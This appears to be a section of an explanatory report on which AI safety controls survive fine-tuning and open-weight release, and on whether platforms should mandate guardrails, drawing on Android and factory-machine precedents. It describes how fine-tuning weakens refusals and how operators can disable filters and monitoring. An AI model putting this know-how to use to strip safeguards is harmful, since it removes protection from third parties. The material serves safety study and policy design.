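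GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, but researchers have since found the same problem in others. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models from Meta and Mistral on Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar collection, after removing safety-related questions from both. When given 440 unsafe instructions, every fine-tuned model complied with substantially more of them than the original model did.

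The size of the increase depended partly on chance. Fraser and colleagues trained each combination of model and data five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, two versions of Meta's model trained on the same data complied with 73 and 82 per cent of the unsafe instructions, a difference of about 40 answers. A developer who retrains a model on the same data therefore can't assume that earlier test results still hold.

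Complying with a request does not always cause harm. In one example, the fine-tuned Meta model complied with a hate-speech request by writing something essentially harmless. The benchmark also includes requests for medical or legal advice, and a wrong answer to one of those does a different kind of harm from help with a crime.

Later papers extend the finding to other data and model types. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two small models became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on school maths problems, though less so than after fine-tuning on harmful data. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) finds the problem in models that process sound. These studies mostly used small models, so they are weak evidence of how much safety the largest current models would lose.

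Fraser and colleagues had Meta's model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than the versions trained on the datasets' original answers. The damage therefore seems to come from the new content or style rather than the mechanics of training. The retailer is fine-tuning to get a new style, so its model may be at risk.

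*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that routes the model's output towards a refusal. This would also explain why developers can restore lost refusals. Restoring them ought to be harder if fine-tuning had removed the model's ability to recognise harmful requests.

*RefusalGuard* proposes a fine-tuning method that better preserves a model's refusals but can reduce its accuracy. In one set of the paper's tests, a model fine-tuned the ordinary way solved 72.5 per cent of the maths problems, while one fine-tuned with RefusalGuard solved 63.5 per cent. A tutoring company might reasonably hesitate to use a method that lowers accuracy by nine percentage points.

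### Checks before and after fine-tuning

When a provider fine-tunes a model on a customer's behalf, the customer uploads the examples and never receives the weights. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the usual safeguard, in which classifiers screen the examples before training and the provider rejects a dataset if they flag too much of it. Screening requires the provider to inspect customers' data, which may include private emails. It also does little to prevent accidental damage, because the retailer's emails would pass and could still weaken the model's refusals.

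Testing a model after training deals with that problem more directly. Qi and colleagues proposed giving each fine-tuned model a large set of harmful instructions and releasing it only if it passes. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) explores a more thorough version, in which an AI agent reads the training data and compares the fine-tuned model with the original. In an example with 1,000 harmless Alpaca samples, the original gave harmful responses 5.33 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model 7.33 per cent, and the agent rated the risk as minimal.

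Those percentages would fit 8 and 11 harmful responses out of 150. If the test was that small, the difference could easily be chance, but the test could also miss a real loss of several percentage points. Developers can run a larger comparison by giving both models the same few hundred harmful prompts, and they can repeat it whenever they retrain. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers probably don't know that their fine-tuned model is less safe, but the researchers didn't survey any developers.

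Fewer customers will have a provider to do this checking, because OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning (*Deprecations*). Under the notice to customers, quoted in the developer forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying models. Customers who want to fine-tune after that date may turn to downloadable models, where no provider will screen their data or test the result.

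### Open weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. If the retailer runs such a model on its own server, it doesn't need a key from a provider, and no provider receives its customers' messages, which is a good reason to run one. Müller's clinical software could also use an open-weight model to process self-harm notes without Microsoft's filter blocking them.

In terms of the earlier graph, the developer then controls everything between the application and the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that whoever runs the model can disable its refusals, the monitoring and any means of intervening. A separate guardrail such as Llama Guard is still useful, but only if the developer chooses to run it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that such a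 guardrail also can't stop anyone from changing the weights.

If the developer runs her own model, she could still put Qwen3Guard in front of it and set the threshold to suit complaints about drivers. That might screen the shop's messages better than a general filter would, but the platform can't require it or find out whether she did it.

She may not have to accept a much weaker model either. *TamperBench* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. If the retailer uses an open-weight model through a cloud platform, the platform can still screen each request, log it and suspend the account. The platform loses these controls if the retailer downloads the weights and hosts the model itself.

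### Which controls survive

According to Ansari's survey of ways to govern AI, a control outside the model survives fine-tuning unless the person who fine-tunes the model also runs that control. Sandboxes and tool limits, which are in the software around the model, survive unless that person controls the software. A provider's classifiers, rate limits and account suspensions survive unless that person controls the platform. The table applies this distinction to the retailer.

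| Control | Developer moves to another provider | Provider fine-tunes the model for her | Developer runs open weights herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The new model's refusals apply | May weaken | May weaken, and she can remove them |
| Platform's filter | Doesn't run; the new provider may have one | Can still run | Doesn't run |
| Sandbox and tool limits in her own software | Work if she keeps them | Work if she keeps them | Work if she keeps them |
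| Account suspension | Ends access only to the old provider | Works | No account to suspend |
| £100 refund limit in the payment system | Works | Works | Works |

The refund limit works in every column because it doesn't depend on the model, but it doesn't help with harmful text, which can do damage as soon as a customer reads it.

Ansari also rated how ready each of the twenty mechanisms is. The fifteen with commercial foundations make up the top category.

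| Rating | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 15 | Filtering a model's output |
| Near-term, roughly 2–3 years | 2 | Hardware that can prove which model it is running |
| Requires research, roughly 5–10 years | 2 | A mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request as a form of oversight |

"Currently deployable" means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology in production, not that the control is complete or hard to defeat. Ansari rated separately whether each mechanism is adequate against developers, deployers, users and fine-tuners of low, medium and high capability. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a low-capability user, but none is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Output filtering is adequate against a low-capability deployer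 but not a medium-capability one, because a deployer who hosts the model can switch the filter off.

These ratings are deliberately pessimistic about fine-tuning. Ansari rates output filtering as inadequate against a medium-capability fine-tuner, even though a separate classifier on the platform may still work after the model is fine-tuned. If the retailer fine-tunes through a provider that keeps its classifier running, the filter is more useful to the retailer than the rating suggests.

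In the small reliability check described earlier, the second rater agreed with five of seven readiness ratings and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If *a* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance, then

*κ* = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Here *a* is 5/7, or 0.71, and the reported kappa of 0.53 implies that chance agreement, *e*, is about 0.39. It is this high because most mechanisms received the same rating. A weighted kappa, which treats a one-step disagreement as minor, is 0.74, but Ansari warns that changing a single rating would move it by about 0.13. Only one rater scored the mechanisms against different adversaries. The distinction between controls inside and outside the model holds without these ratings, but the exact counts are less certain.

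### Safeguards built to resist removal

Refusals are the only control in the table that a provider can build into downloadable weights, so researchers are trying to make such built-in safeguards harder to remove. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the aim is for removal to take an effort closer to retraining the whole model than to a few steps of fine-tuning. Removal would still be possible, but it could be too expensive for most people.

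A provider can train the finished model so that later changes don't easily undo its refusals, or use unlearning to try to remove dangerous knowledge from it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning* aims to stop a released model from acquiring a forbidden ability through later training, while leaving it useful for everything else. A provider can also filter the original training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material.

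Filtering training data has produced one of the strongest published results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted relearning it through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words), and the filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The earlier methods tested, which modify a finished model, lasted less than a tenth as long.

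However, a model can use information it never learned. If it can search the web, it may find the missing material and explain it to the user. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes this as an unsolved problem for safeguards designed to resist removal. Not having learned the material might still limit the model, since people who know a field search it better than novices do, and the same may be true of models. The paper reports no known direct test of this in large models as of August 2026.

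Unlearning has weaker support. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that unlearning has tended to obscure dangerous knowledge without removing it, and that small changes to a model have undone even leading methods. The framework also mentions research on mathematically verifiable safety limits, which nobody has yet demonstrated at the scale of leading models.

Researchers have tested these defences in different ways, so it is hard to say which is best. *TamperBench* tries to fix this by putting 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports more investment in such safeguards but calls them early-stage and technically demanding.

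Even a perfect safeguard of this kind would do little for the furniture shop. A provider can leave weapons research out of a model because hardly any customer needs it, but the shop's assistant has to understand a complaint about a threatening driver and issue refunds. Removal-resistant safeguards are therefore most promising for a few extreme dangers, and the developer still has to deal with the rest.

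### Contracts, indemnities and law

Contracts and laws can still bind a developer who controls the model and the software around it. The simplest example is a provider's usage policy. According to Ansari, Anthropic's policy provides for slowing a customer's access, then suspending it, then ending it. This threat is serious for a firm whose product depends on Claude, but mild for one that can switch models in an afternoon.

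A provider also has to notice the violation. For certain powerful models, Google's cloud keeps prompts and replies for 60 days, regardless of how the model's own provider handles data. The provider of a downloaded model doesn't receive prompts or replies, so it usually has to rely on a licence and on somebody reporting a breach. Qi and colleagues suggested that such licences could require a fine-tuned model to pass specified safety tests before release, but acknowledged that this would be difficult to enforce.

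Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft agrees to defend customers against copyright claims over what its models produce. To keep this cover, customers must leave some filters on in certain situations, according to Microsoft's 2024 guide to content filters. One paragraph of the guide describes the filters for copyrighted text and code as off by default, but a table lists them as on, so customers who rely on the cover should check their actual settings.

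The strength of this incentive depends on the business. If a firm has a yearly chance *q* of facing a copyright claim that would cost it *D*, giving up the cover costs it about *qD* a year. For the retailer, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £500,000 claim, that is £500, little more than one day's guardrail cost in the earlier example. A firm whose product writes song lyrics might face a 1 in 10 chance of the same claim, which makes the cover worth £50,000 a year. The commitment covers only copyright, so it protects neither firm if its assistant threatens a customer.

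Liability for other kinds of harm was unclear when Qi and colleagues discussed it in 2023. If a developer's fine-tuning removes a safeguard and somebody is hurt, the fine-tuning may break the causal chain back to the model's original provider. The researchers doubted that existing law would clearly hold anyone liable. They advised that a company fine-tuning a tutoring app for schoolchildren invest as much in safety as the original provider had.

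The European Union's AI Act assigns some duties more clearly. Article 25, as adopted in 2024, treats a company as the provider of a high-risk AI system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

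A furniture shop's customer-service assistant is not normally high-risk. But if the shop used the same assistant to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, the shop would become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that include managing risks, keeping records and arranging human oversight. The original provider would generally have to supply the shop with information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. These duties don't depend on where the model runs, so the shop couldn't avoid them by downloading the weights.

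Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider, but as a rough test, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

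Ordinary fine-tuning falls far short of that. For a given model, computing use is roughly proportional to the amount of training text, so if the original trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modification would have to train on about 5 trillion. The retailer's 15,000 emails, at 500 tokens each and with five passes through the data, come to 37.5 million tokens, less than 1/100,000 of that amount. Yet Fraser and colleagues used about the same number of examples, with up to five passes, and every model they fine-tuned on the original Alpaca or Dolly answers became substantially more willing to comply with unsafe instructions.

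## Choosing between mandatory controls and developer freedom

Some developers will run without a guardrail unless the platform requires one. But the requirement applies only to developers who stay on the platform, so if it is too strict, some will move to a model with no guardrail. The right rule depends on who is harmed when a control is missing, how often the control is wrong, and how easily developers can leave.

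### The case for enforcement

People harmed by a missing control usually had no say in removing it. Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, made this argument about phone apps that failed to check which server they were talking to. One developer turned the check off for every user because some wanted to connect to blogs that would have failed it. Fahl and colleagues concluded that developers should not be able to put users' information at risk without the users knowing. The retailer is similarly tempted to drop its guardrail, since most of the losses from an incident fall on other people.

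The least careful developer can also set the level of risk for everyone. Imagine that 1,000 shops use the same model, each with a guardrail that catches 90 per cent of harmful requests, and that ten of them switch it off. If harmful requests are spread evenly, the overall catch rate falls only to 89.1 per cent. But someone who is determined to misuse the model can try one shop after another until he reaches one of the ten, where the catch rate is zero. In general, if developer *i* handles a share *w*ᵢ of the traffic and catches a share *d*ᵢ of the harmful requests, accidental harm depends on the average,

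Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

while determined misuse depends on the smallest *d*ᵢ. Better guardrails at the other 990 shops don't raise that minimum.

Enforcement also makes it clearer who is responsible. One iPhone developer told Fahl and colleagues that he had trusted a popular networking library without testing it, and the library left the check off by default. The library's author could reply that testing was the developer's job. If the platform runs the check, the platform alone is responsible for any fault in it, and one correction reaches every app.

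### The case for freedom

*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), which introduces a guardrail product of the same name, argues that different businesses need different rules. For example, a bank may care most about leaked data and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing site may want to turn off the filter for political content. Wang works on the product, but the examples are reasonable.

Developers also have information that a platform lacks. The retailer's developers know that customers quote rude drivers, and Müller knew that psychiatrists have to write about self-harm. Lawyers and content moderators handle similar material. A platform that looks only at averages can easily overlook these users. If clinics send 5 per cent of its traffic and the filter wrongly blocks 30 per cent of their requests but only 0.5 per cent of everyone else's, it wrongly blocks about 2 per cent of requests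 overall. That looks tolerable, even though the product is nearly useless to a clinic.

Mandatory controls also give a few companies a lot of power over what other people's software can discuss. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked, biologists at firms without an exemption could not use the model for that work from launch. They could complain to Anthropic, but they had no vote on the rule and no independent body to appeal to. Competition helps only if another provider offers a comparable model with a different rule.

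The case for mandatory controls is strongest for rare catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons. Developers have the best case for freedom when context decides whether text is harmful, as with the complaint about the driver.

### Four designs

A platform can make a control opt-in, turn it on by default but let developers turn it off freely, enforce a minimum that developers may exceed, or prevent developers from changing it at all.

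| Design | What the developer can do | Example | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Turn the control on | Google's adjustable filters for recent Gemini models | Harms that fall mainly on the developer or affect few products, such as an assistant that wanders off the subject |
| On by default, free opt-out | Turn it off at any time | Auto mode in Claude Code | Common harms that people can repair, such as an agent deleting files that have a backup |
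| Enforced minimum | Make it stricter but not laxer | An organisation-wide guardrail on Amazon Bedrock | Harms to other people that look different in each product, such as threats or leaked personal details |
| Fully fixed | Nothing, without the provider's approval | Anthropic's classifiers on Fable | Harms so severe that one failure is too many, and that few customers have a good reason to risk |

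*Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025), a survey of the risks of AI in programming, argues for stricter controls on systems that act more independently and could do more damage. This rule is sensible for agents but works less well for text, because a chatbot that can't take any action can still explain how to make a poison.

One product can use all four designs. The retailer's assistant might have a fixed control against weapons advice, an enforced minimum level of filtering for threats in its replies, a default filter for swearing and an optional one for questions unrelated to furniture. The retailer's developers could then adjust most of what customers notice.

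A platform that enforces a minimum level of filtering needs a clear definition of "stricter". This is easy when only the threshold differs, since a filter that blocks at a score of 0.5 is stricter than the same filter at 0.7. But if a developer wants to replace the platform's filter with one that catches more threats and less fraud, neither filter is stricter overall. The platform then has to decide which harm matters more, or require both filters and accept more wrong blocks.

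### When a mandate drives traffic away

Suppose a platform's developers voluntarily screen 60 per cent of its traffic. A mandate would screen everything except the traffic that leaves, so it covers more only while less than 40 per cent leaves. In general, if *v* is the share that developers screen voluntarily and *x* the share that leaves, the mandate screens 1 − *x* of the original traffic and covers more when

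*x* < 1 − *v*.

| For every 100,000 requests | Screened | Not screened by this platform |
|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Mandate, 10% leaves | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Mandate, 45% leaves | 55,000 | 45,000 |

The last row can occur only if some careful developers leave too. Only 40,000 requests were originally unscreened, so at least 5,000 of the 45,000 that left must have come from developers who were already screening. They would have little reason to leave if the mandate required no more than they were already doing. A platform can therefore avoid most of this risk by setting its minimum at or below the level its careful customers already use.

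The calculation ignores several things that could change the result:

- Another provider may screen the traffic that leaves. If it screens a share *s*, total coverage is 1 − *x* + *sx*. With 45 per cent leaving and *s* at 20 per cent, coverage is 64 per cent, so the mandate comes out ahead.
- Harmful requests may be more likely to leave. If the 10 per cent of traffic that leaves contains half the harmful requests, the mandate screens only half of them.
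- Coverage is not the same as accuracy. A mandated filter that catches 60 per cent of harmful requests on 90 per cent of traffic stops 54 per cent of them, if they are evenly spread. A better filter that catches 95 per cent on 60 per cent of traffic stops 57 per cent.
- Screening another 30,000 requests also means more wrong blocks, about 600 at a rate of 2 per cent.
- The platform can no longer log the traffic that leaves or suspend the accounts behind it.

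Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much traffic leaves a platform after it tightens its rules. Müller's warning that his firm would have to switch providers shows that some developers consider leaving.

### Certificate checks in Android apps

Phone apps offer better data on how developers respond when a platform changes its rules. When an app opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate, a digital document meant to prove its identity. The app should check that an organisation it trusts has signed the certificate and that the name on it matches the server. If the app skips this check, someone who controls the network can pose as the server and read the user's password.

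Android did the check correctly by default, but developers could replace it with their own code. Fahl's group studied 13,500 popular apps and found 1,074 with code that accepted any certificate or any name. In a later study, the group contacted 78 developers of vulnerable Android and iPhone apps, and 14 agreed to an interview. Five had turned the check off because their test servers used home-made certificates that would have failed it, and had forgotten to turn it back on before release. Others had copied code from a forum to get rid of an error message, or wanted to accept a customer's home-made certificate. Only one didn't think the problem was worth taking seriously.

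Telling developers about the fault did not usually get it fixed. Three months later, 21 of the 78 had fixed their apps, 51 had not, and the apps of the other six were no longer available. Direct help may have worked better, since nine of the 14 interviewed developers fixed their apps, compared with 12 of the other 64. But the developers who agreed to talk were probably already more concerned about security.

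Fahl and colleagues proposed that the operating system run the check on every connection, and that developers adjust it through settings instead of code. A developer could turn the check off for one app on her own phone, so a forgotten test setting would never reach a customer. They warned that developers would be tempted to break the new system too if it didn't meet their needs, so they examined all 3,464 pieces of code that replaced the standard check in the 13,500 apps. About 97 per cent weakened the check. The rest added useful features, such as a log, which the proposed system offered as settings.

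A compulsory check would also have caused little disruption. Of the servers that the 1,074 vulnerable apps contacted, 97.1 per cent already had valid certificates, so connections to them would have kept working with no effort from the developer.

Google later introduced a milder version. Android 7, released in 2016, let developers adjust the certificate check in a settings file, with a separate section for testing that has no effect in published apps. Android 9, released in 2018, blocked unencrypted connections by default, but developers could still allow them and could still replace the certificate check with their own code.

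In *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2020) examined 1,335,322 free apps. Of the 99,212 with custom settings, 88.87 per cent had made them weaker than the default. That percentage doesn't apply to Android apps in general, because developers who were happy with the defaults had no need to change them.

The apps built for Android 9 or later give a fairer picture of the default. Of these 565,910 apps, 84,060, or 15 per cent, used the settings file to allow unencrypted connections again, and 174,369 used another setting to do the same. If the two groups don't overlap, developers opted out in about 46 per cent of the apps, so a default that developers could freely turn off still covered more than half. Some of the covered apps would have used encryption anyway.

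Many of the opt-outs were unnecessary. Oltrogge and colleagues found 8,935 apps whose developers had exempted servers from encryption even though the servers supported it. Another 1,609 apps contained settings, copied from an advertising library's instructions, that allowed unencrypted connections to any server. According to Oltrogge and colleagues, *Towards HTTPS Everywhere on Android* (Possemato and Fratantonio, 2020) also found that several popular libraries required weaker settings. Possemato and Fratantonio proposed a way to relax the rules for the library alone. Without it, a developer whose advertising library requires weaker settings has to give up either the library or the secure default.

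The opt-in feature, certificate pinning, did far worse than the default. Pinning makes an app accept only certificates the developer has chosen. It used to require custom code and now takes a few lines in the settings file. Seven of the ten developers who accepted help from Fahl and colleagues had chosen to add it, yet Oltrogge and colleagues found it in the settings of only 663 apps. Many apps don't need pinning, but it was still uncommon even after it became easy to add.

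The platform's special section for testing, which gave developers a safe way to test, was more successful. Oltrogge and colleagues found it in 10,085 apps, and found testing certificates in the live settings of 41. More apps may have had this mistake, because the researchers could count only certificates they recognised.

Google announced in 2016 and 2017 that its app store would reject apps with dangerous certificate code, but enforcement was weak. When Oltrogge and colleagues submitted 18 vulnerable test versions, the store accepted 16. A scan of 15,000 published apps found vulnerable code in 5,511, though some of it may never run. A rule that the platform barely checks can be worse than a default that is openly optional, because users may think somebody is protecting them.

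The comparison with AI fails mainly because guardrails are less accurate than certificate checks. A certificate is either valid for a server or not, and nearly all the servers in the study passed, whereas most of a guardrail's blocks can be wrong. The Android results therefore support making very accurate controls mandatory and providing a safe test mode for any control. They only weakly support forcing a clinic to use a filter that blocks its ordinary notes.

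### Guards on industrial machines

Factory workers also bypass safety controls, even though the controls protect their own hands. Many machines have a guard with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens the guard. Workers sometimes tape the switch down or remove the guard. Nobody had a reliable estimate of how often this happened, so the German accident insurers investigated why workers do it in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006).

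KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports the study's estimate that workers bypassed about 37 per cent of protective devices, temporarily or permanently. The estimate came from about 1,000 experts, according to DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation, and not from a count by inspectors. Workers bypassed the guards on recent machines as well as old ones, so replacing old equipment wouldn't have solved the problem.

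According to KANBrief, workers often bypass a guard because the machine has no safe way to do certain jobs, such as setting it up or finding a fault. A worker may need to watch a tool move to line it up, but opening the guard to see it stops the machine. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) says that people come to regard such a guard as harassment.

The international standard for interlocks, ISO 14119, therefore deals with the motive before the lock. In outline, the designer takes these steps:

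1. List the jobs people do on the machine, including setting up, cleaning and clearing faults.
2. For each job, ask whether people can do it with the guard working, and whether bypassing the guard would make it easier, faster or more precise.
3. If there is a motive to bypass the guard, change the machine to remove it, for example by adding a mode in which the tool moves slowly with the guard open.
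4. If some motive remains, make the guard harder to bypass, for example by hiding the switch.

DGUV has a matrix for assessing the incentive to bypass a machine guard. A platform could do the same by listing its customers' tasks, such as testing refunds, sorting abusive reviews and writing clinical notes, and checking whether its filter allows each one. Many platforms have in effect skipped this assessment and gone straight to the last step, locks and approval forms.

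It isn't clear how well the method has worked in factories. DGUV reports that accidents from bypassed guards keep happening, even though rules now oblige manufacturers and operators to prevent incentives for bypassing them. EUROGIP's *Germany* describes a follow-up survey from 2019 to 2022, in which safety specialists thought people tampered with the guards on more than a quarter of machines. Tampering was estimated to cause about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal, and managers tolerated most of it. Accidents were also more common where managers often tolerated tampering.

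The figures of 37 per cent and about a quarter can't be compared to show an improvement, because the first concerns protective devices and the second concerns machines. DGUV also recruited the 839 people in the later survey through trade fairs, journals and social media, which probably attracted people interested in the subject.

Bypassed controls are a harder problem in AI applications than on machines. A developer who loosens a filter mostly puts strangers at risk, whereas a machine operator who bypasses a guard risks his own fingers. An inspector can see tape on a switch but not a threshold inside someone's code. One changed setting also affects every customer of an application, while a bypassed guard endangers the people near one machine. The AI problem is easier in one respect, because a platform can test a new filter on thousands of old messages before putting it into use.

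### What a good exemption contains

Some jobs need an exemption even after a platform has improved the control. The failures in the two precedents and the earlier examples suggest what an exemption should contain.

| Part | Failure it prevents | Example for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | Nobody remembers the setting or feels responsible for it | The developer in charge of the complaints form |
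| Narrow scope | A problem in one place weakens the control everywhere | Only the threat filter, and only on messages sent through that form |
| An expiry date | A test setting stays in use for years | 90 days, with a reminder after 75 |
| A substitute control | Nothing else deals with the danger | Replies still go through the stricter filter, and the £100 refund limit still applies |
| A log | Nobody can tell what the exemption let through | Each message that the normal setting would have blocked |

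Each exemption should be in the name of a person, not a shared account, and that person should have to transfer it to someone else when they leave. Fahl and colleagues suggested that their option for turning off the check during testing should work only on phones registered to known developers, so that ordinary users couldn't turn the check off by mistake.

Developers tend to request broader exemptions than they need when those are easier to write. Of the apps for Android 9 or later that allowed unencrypted connections in the settings file, 57,123 allowed them for all servers and 34,246 for particular servers (some did both). A form with a field for the affected messages would help, and it would help more if the broad option required a second approval.

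When an exemption from an AI safety filter expires, the normal filter should come back on. Expiry dates for certificate pinning on Android have the opposite effect. After the date, the app accepts a wider range of certificates, so a developer who forgets it weakens the app's security. Oltrogge and colleagues found such dates in 130 apps. For AI exemptions, a reminder before the expiry date matters because otherwise a retailer might discover the change only when its assistant starts refusing to handle complaints.

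The substitute has to deal with the same danger as the control it replaces, as AISI's tests with the classifiers off showed. For the complaints form, the danger is that the assistant responds badly to a threatening message, so a stricter check on its reply is a sensible substitute. Better staff training wouldn't address that danger, because no employee reads the reply before the customer does.

The log helps protect people only if someone reads it. That should be someone other than the person who wanted the exemption, because the German survey suggests that managers often know about tampering and allow it. If the log shows that the exemption let through 3,000 ordinary complaints and two real threats, the platform can renew the exemption with some confidence.

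Platforms should also count requests for exemptions. If one clinic asks to relax the self-harm filter, the platform should probably grant an exemption, but if most clinics ask, the filter is wrong for clinical work and the platform should build a version for clinics. Until then, it has to decide on requests quickly, because a developer who waits six weeks for permission to run a test may well switch to another model.

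### Making the minimum cheap to meet

A platform will need fewer exemptions if the minimum controls it requires block as little harmless traffic as possible. For example, it can set a limit on missed attacks and then, among the guardrails that meet it, choose the one that blocks the least harmless traffic.

If a guardrail returns a score, statisticians already have a method for choosing the threshold. They try different values on test messages that nobody used to build the guardrail, and keep the most permissive value that passes a statistical test. But many guardrails return only a verdict. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, extend the idea to general language models whose only setting is a written instruction. If *R* is the share of attacks that an instruction misses and *U* the share of harmless messages it lets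 through, they look for the instruction that gives

the highest *U* with *R* ≤ *α*,

where *α* is the limit, and they allow a probability of at most *δ* that the chosen instruction breaks it.

To see how the guarantee works, suppose the retailer tests one instruction on *m* attacks and it misses none. If its true miss rate were above *α*, the chance of this would be less than (1 − *α*)ᵐ. With *α* and *δ* both at 10 per cent, 22 attacks are enough, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. If the retailer tries 20 instructions, one might pass by luck. Jawad and colleagues' simpler method corrects for this by dividing the permitted error, *δ*, by the number of instructions, which raises the requirement to 51 attacks without a miss.

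That method starts with a fixed set of 20 instructions, and in 4 of 12 trials none of them could meet the limit with enough certainty. A second method rewrites the instructions as it learns which ones fail, with safeguards against fitting them to the test. It succeeded in all 12 trials. The table shows its results with GPT-5.4 mini as the guardrail, on two sets of messages meant to manipulate a model.

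| Limit on misses | Hidden in other text: missed | Hidden in other text: harmless blocked | Typed by the user: missed | Typed by the user: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 0% |

The miss rates all stayed within the limits, but a strict limit can cause many wrong blocks. If the retailer's traffic resembled the harder set, the guardrail would block about 11,000 harmless messages a day even at the loosest limit. Jawad and colleagues guarantee only the miss rate and leave controlling wrong blocks at the same time to future work. The guarantee also no longer holds if the customers, the attacks or the underlying model change, and it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the guardrail.

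Even so, a limit on misses would be a better basis for a mandate than a list of approved products. The platform could accept any guardrail that passed its test, and developers would compete to find the one that blocked the fewest customers. The platform would have to choose the test messages and keep them secret, because a developer who picked her own could make almost any guardrail pass.

Policies that change with each request can reduce wrong blocks further. In the system that Wang and Li describe, each request can state which categories to check and set a threshold *τ*. The guardrail calculates the probability that the text is unsafe and flags the text if that probability reaches *τ*. The retailer could use 0.7 for customers' complaints, where people quote threats, and 0.5 for the assistant's replies. Wang and Li call 0.3 "low" and 0.7 "high", although a threshold of 0.3 flags more text,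 so developers should set the number themselves.

On its own, this is an opt-in control, since whoever writes the request can also empty the list of categories. A platform can combine it with an enforced minimum. If the developer chooses a threshold *τ*₁ and the highest threshold the platform permits is *τ*₂, the guardrail should use

min(*τ*₁, *τ*₂),

and it should check every category that either of them selects. With *τ*₂ at 0.8 for threats, the retailer could use 0.7 for its complaints form without asking anyone. If the shop copied a test setting of 0.95 to the live website, the guardrail would use 0.8 instead.
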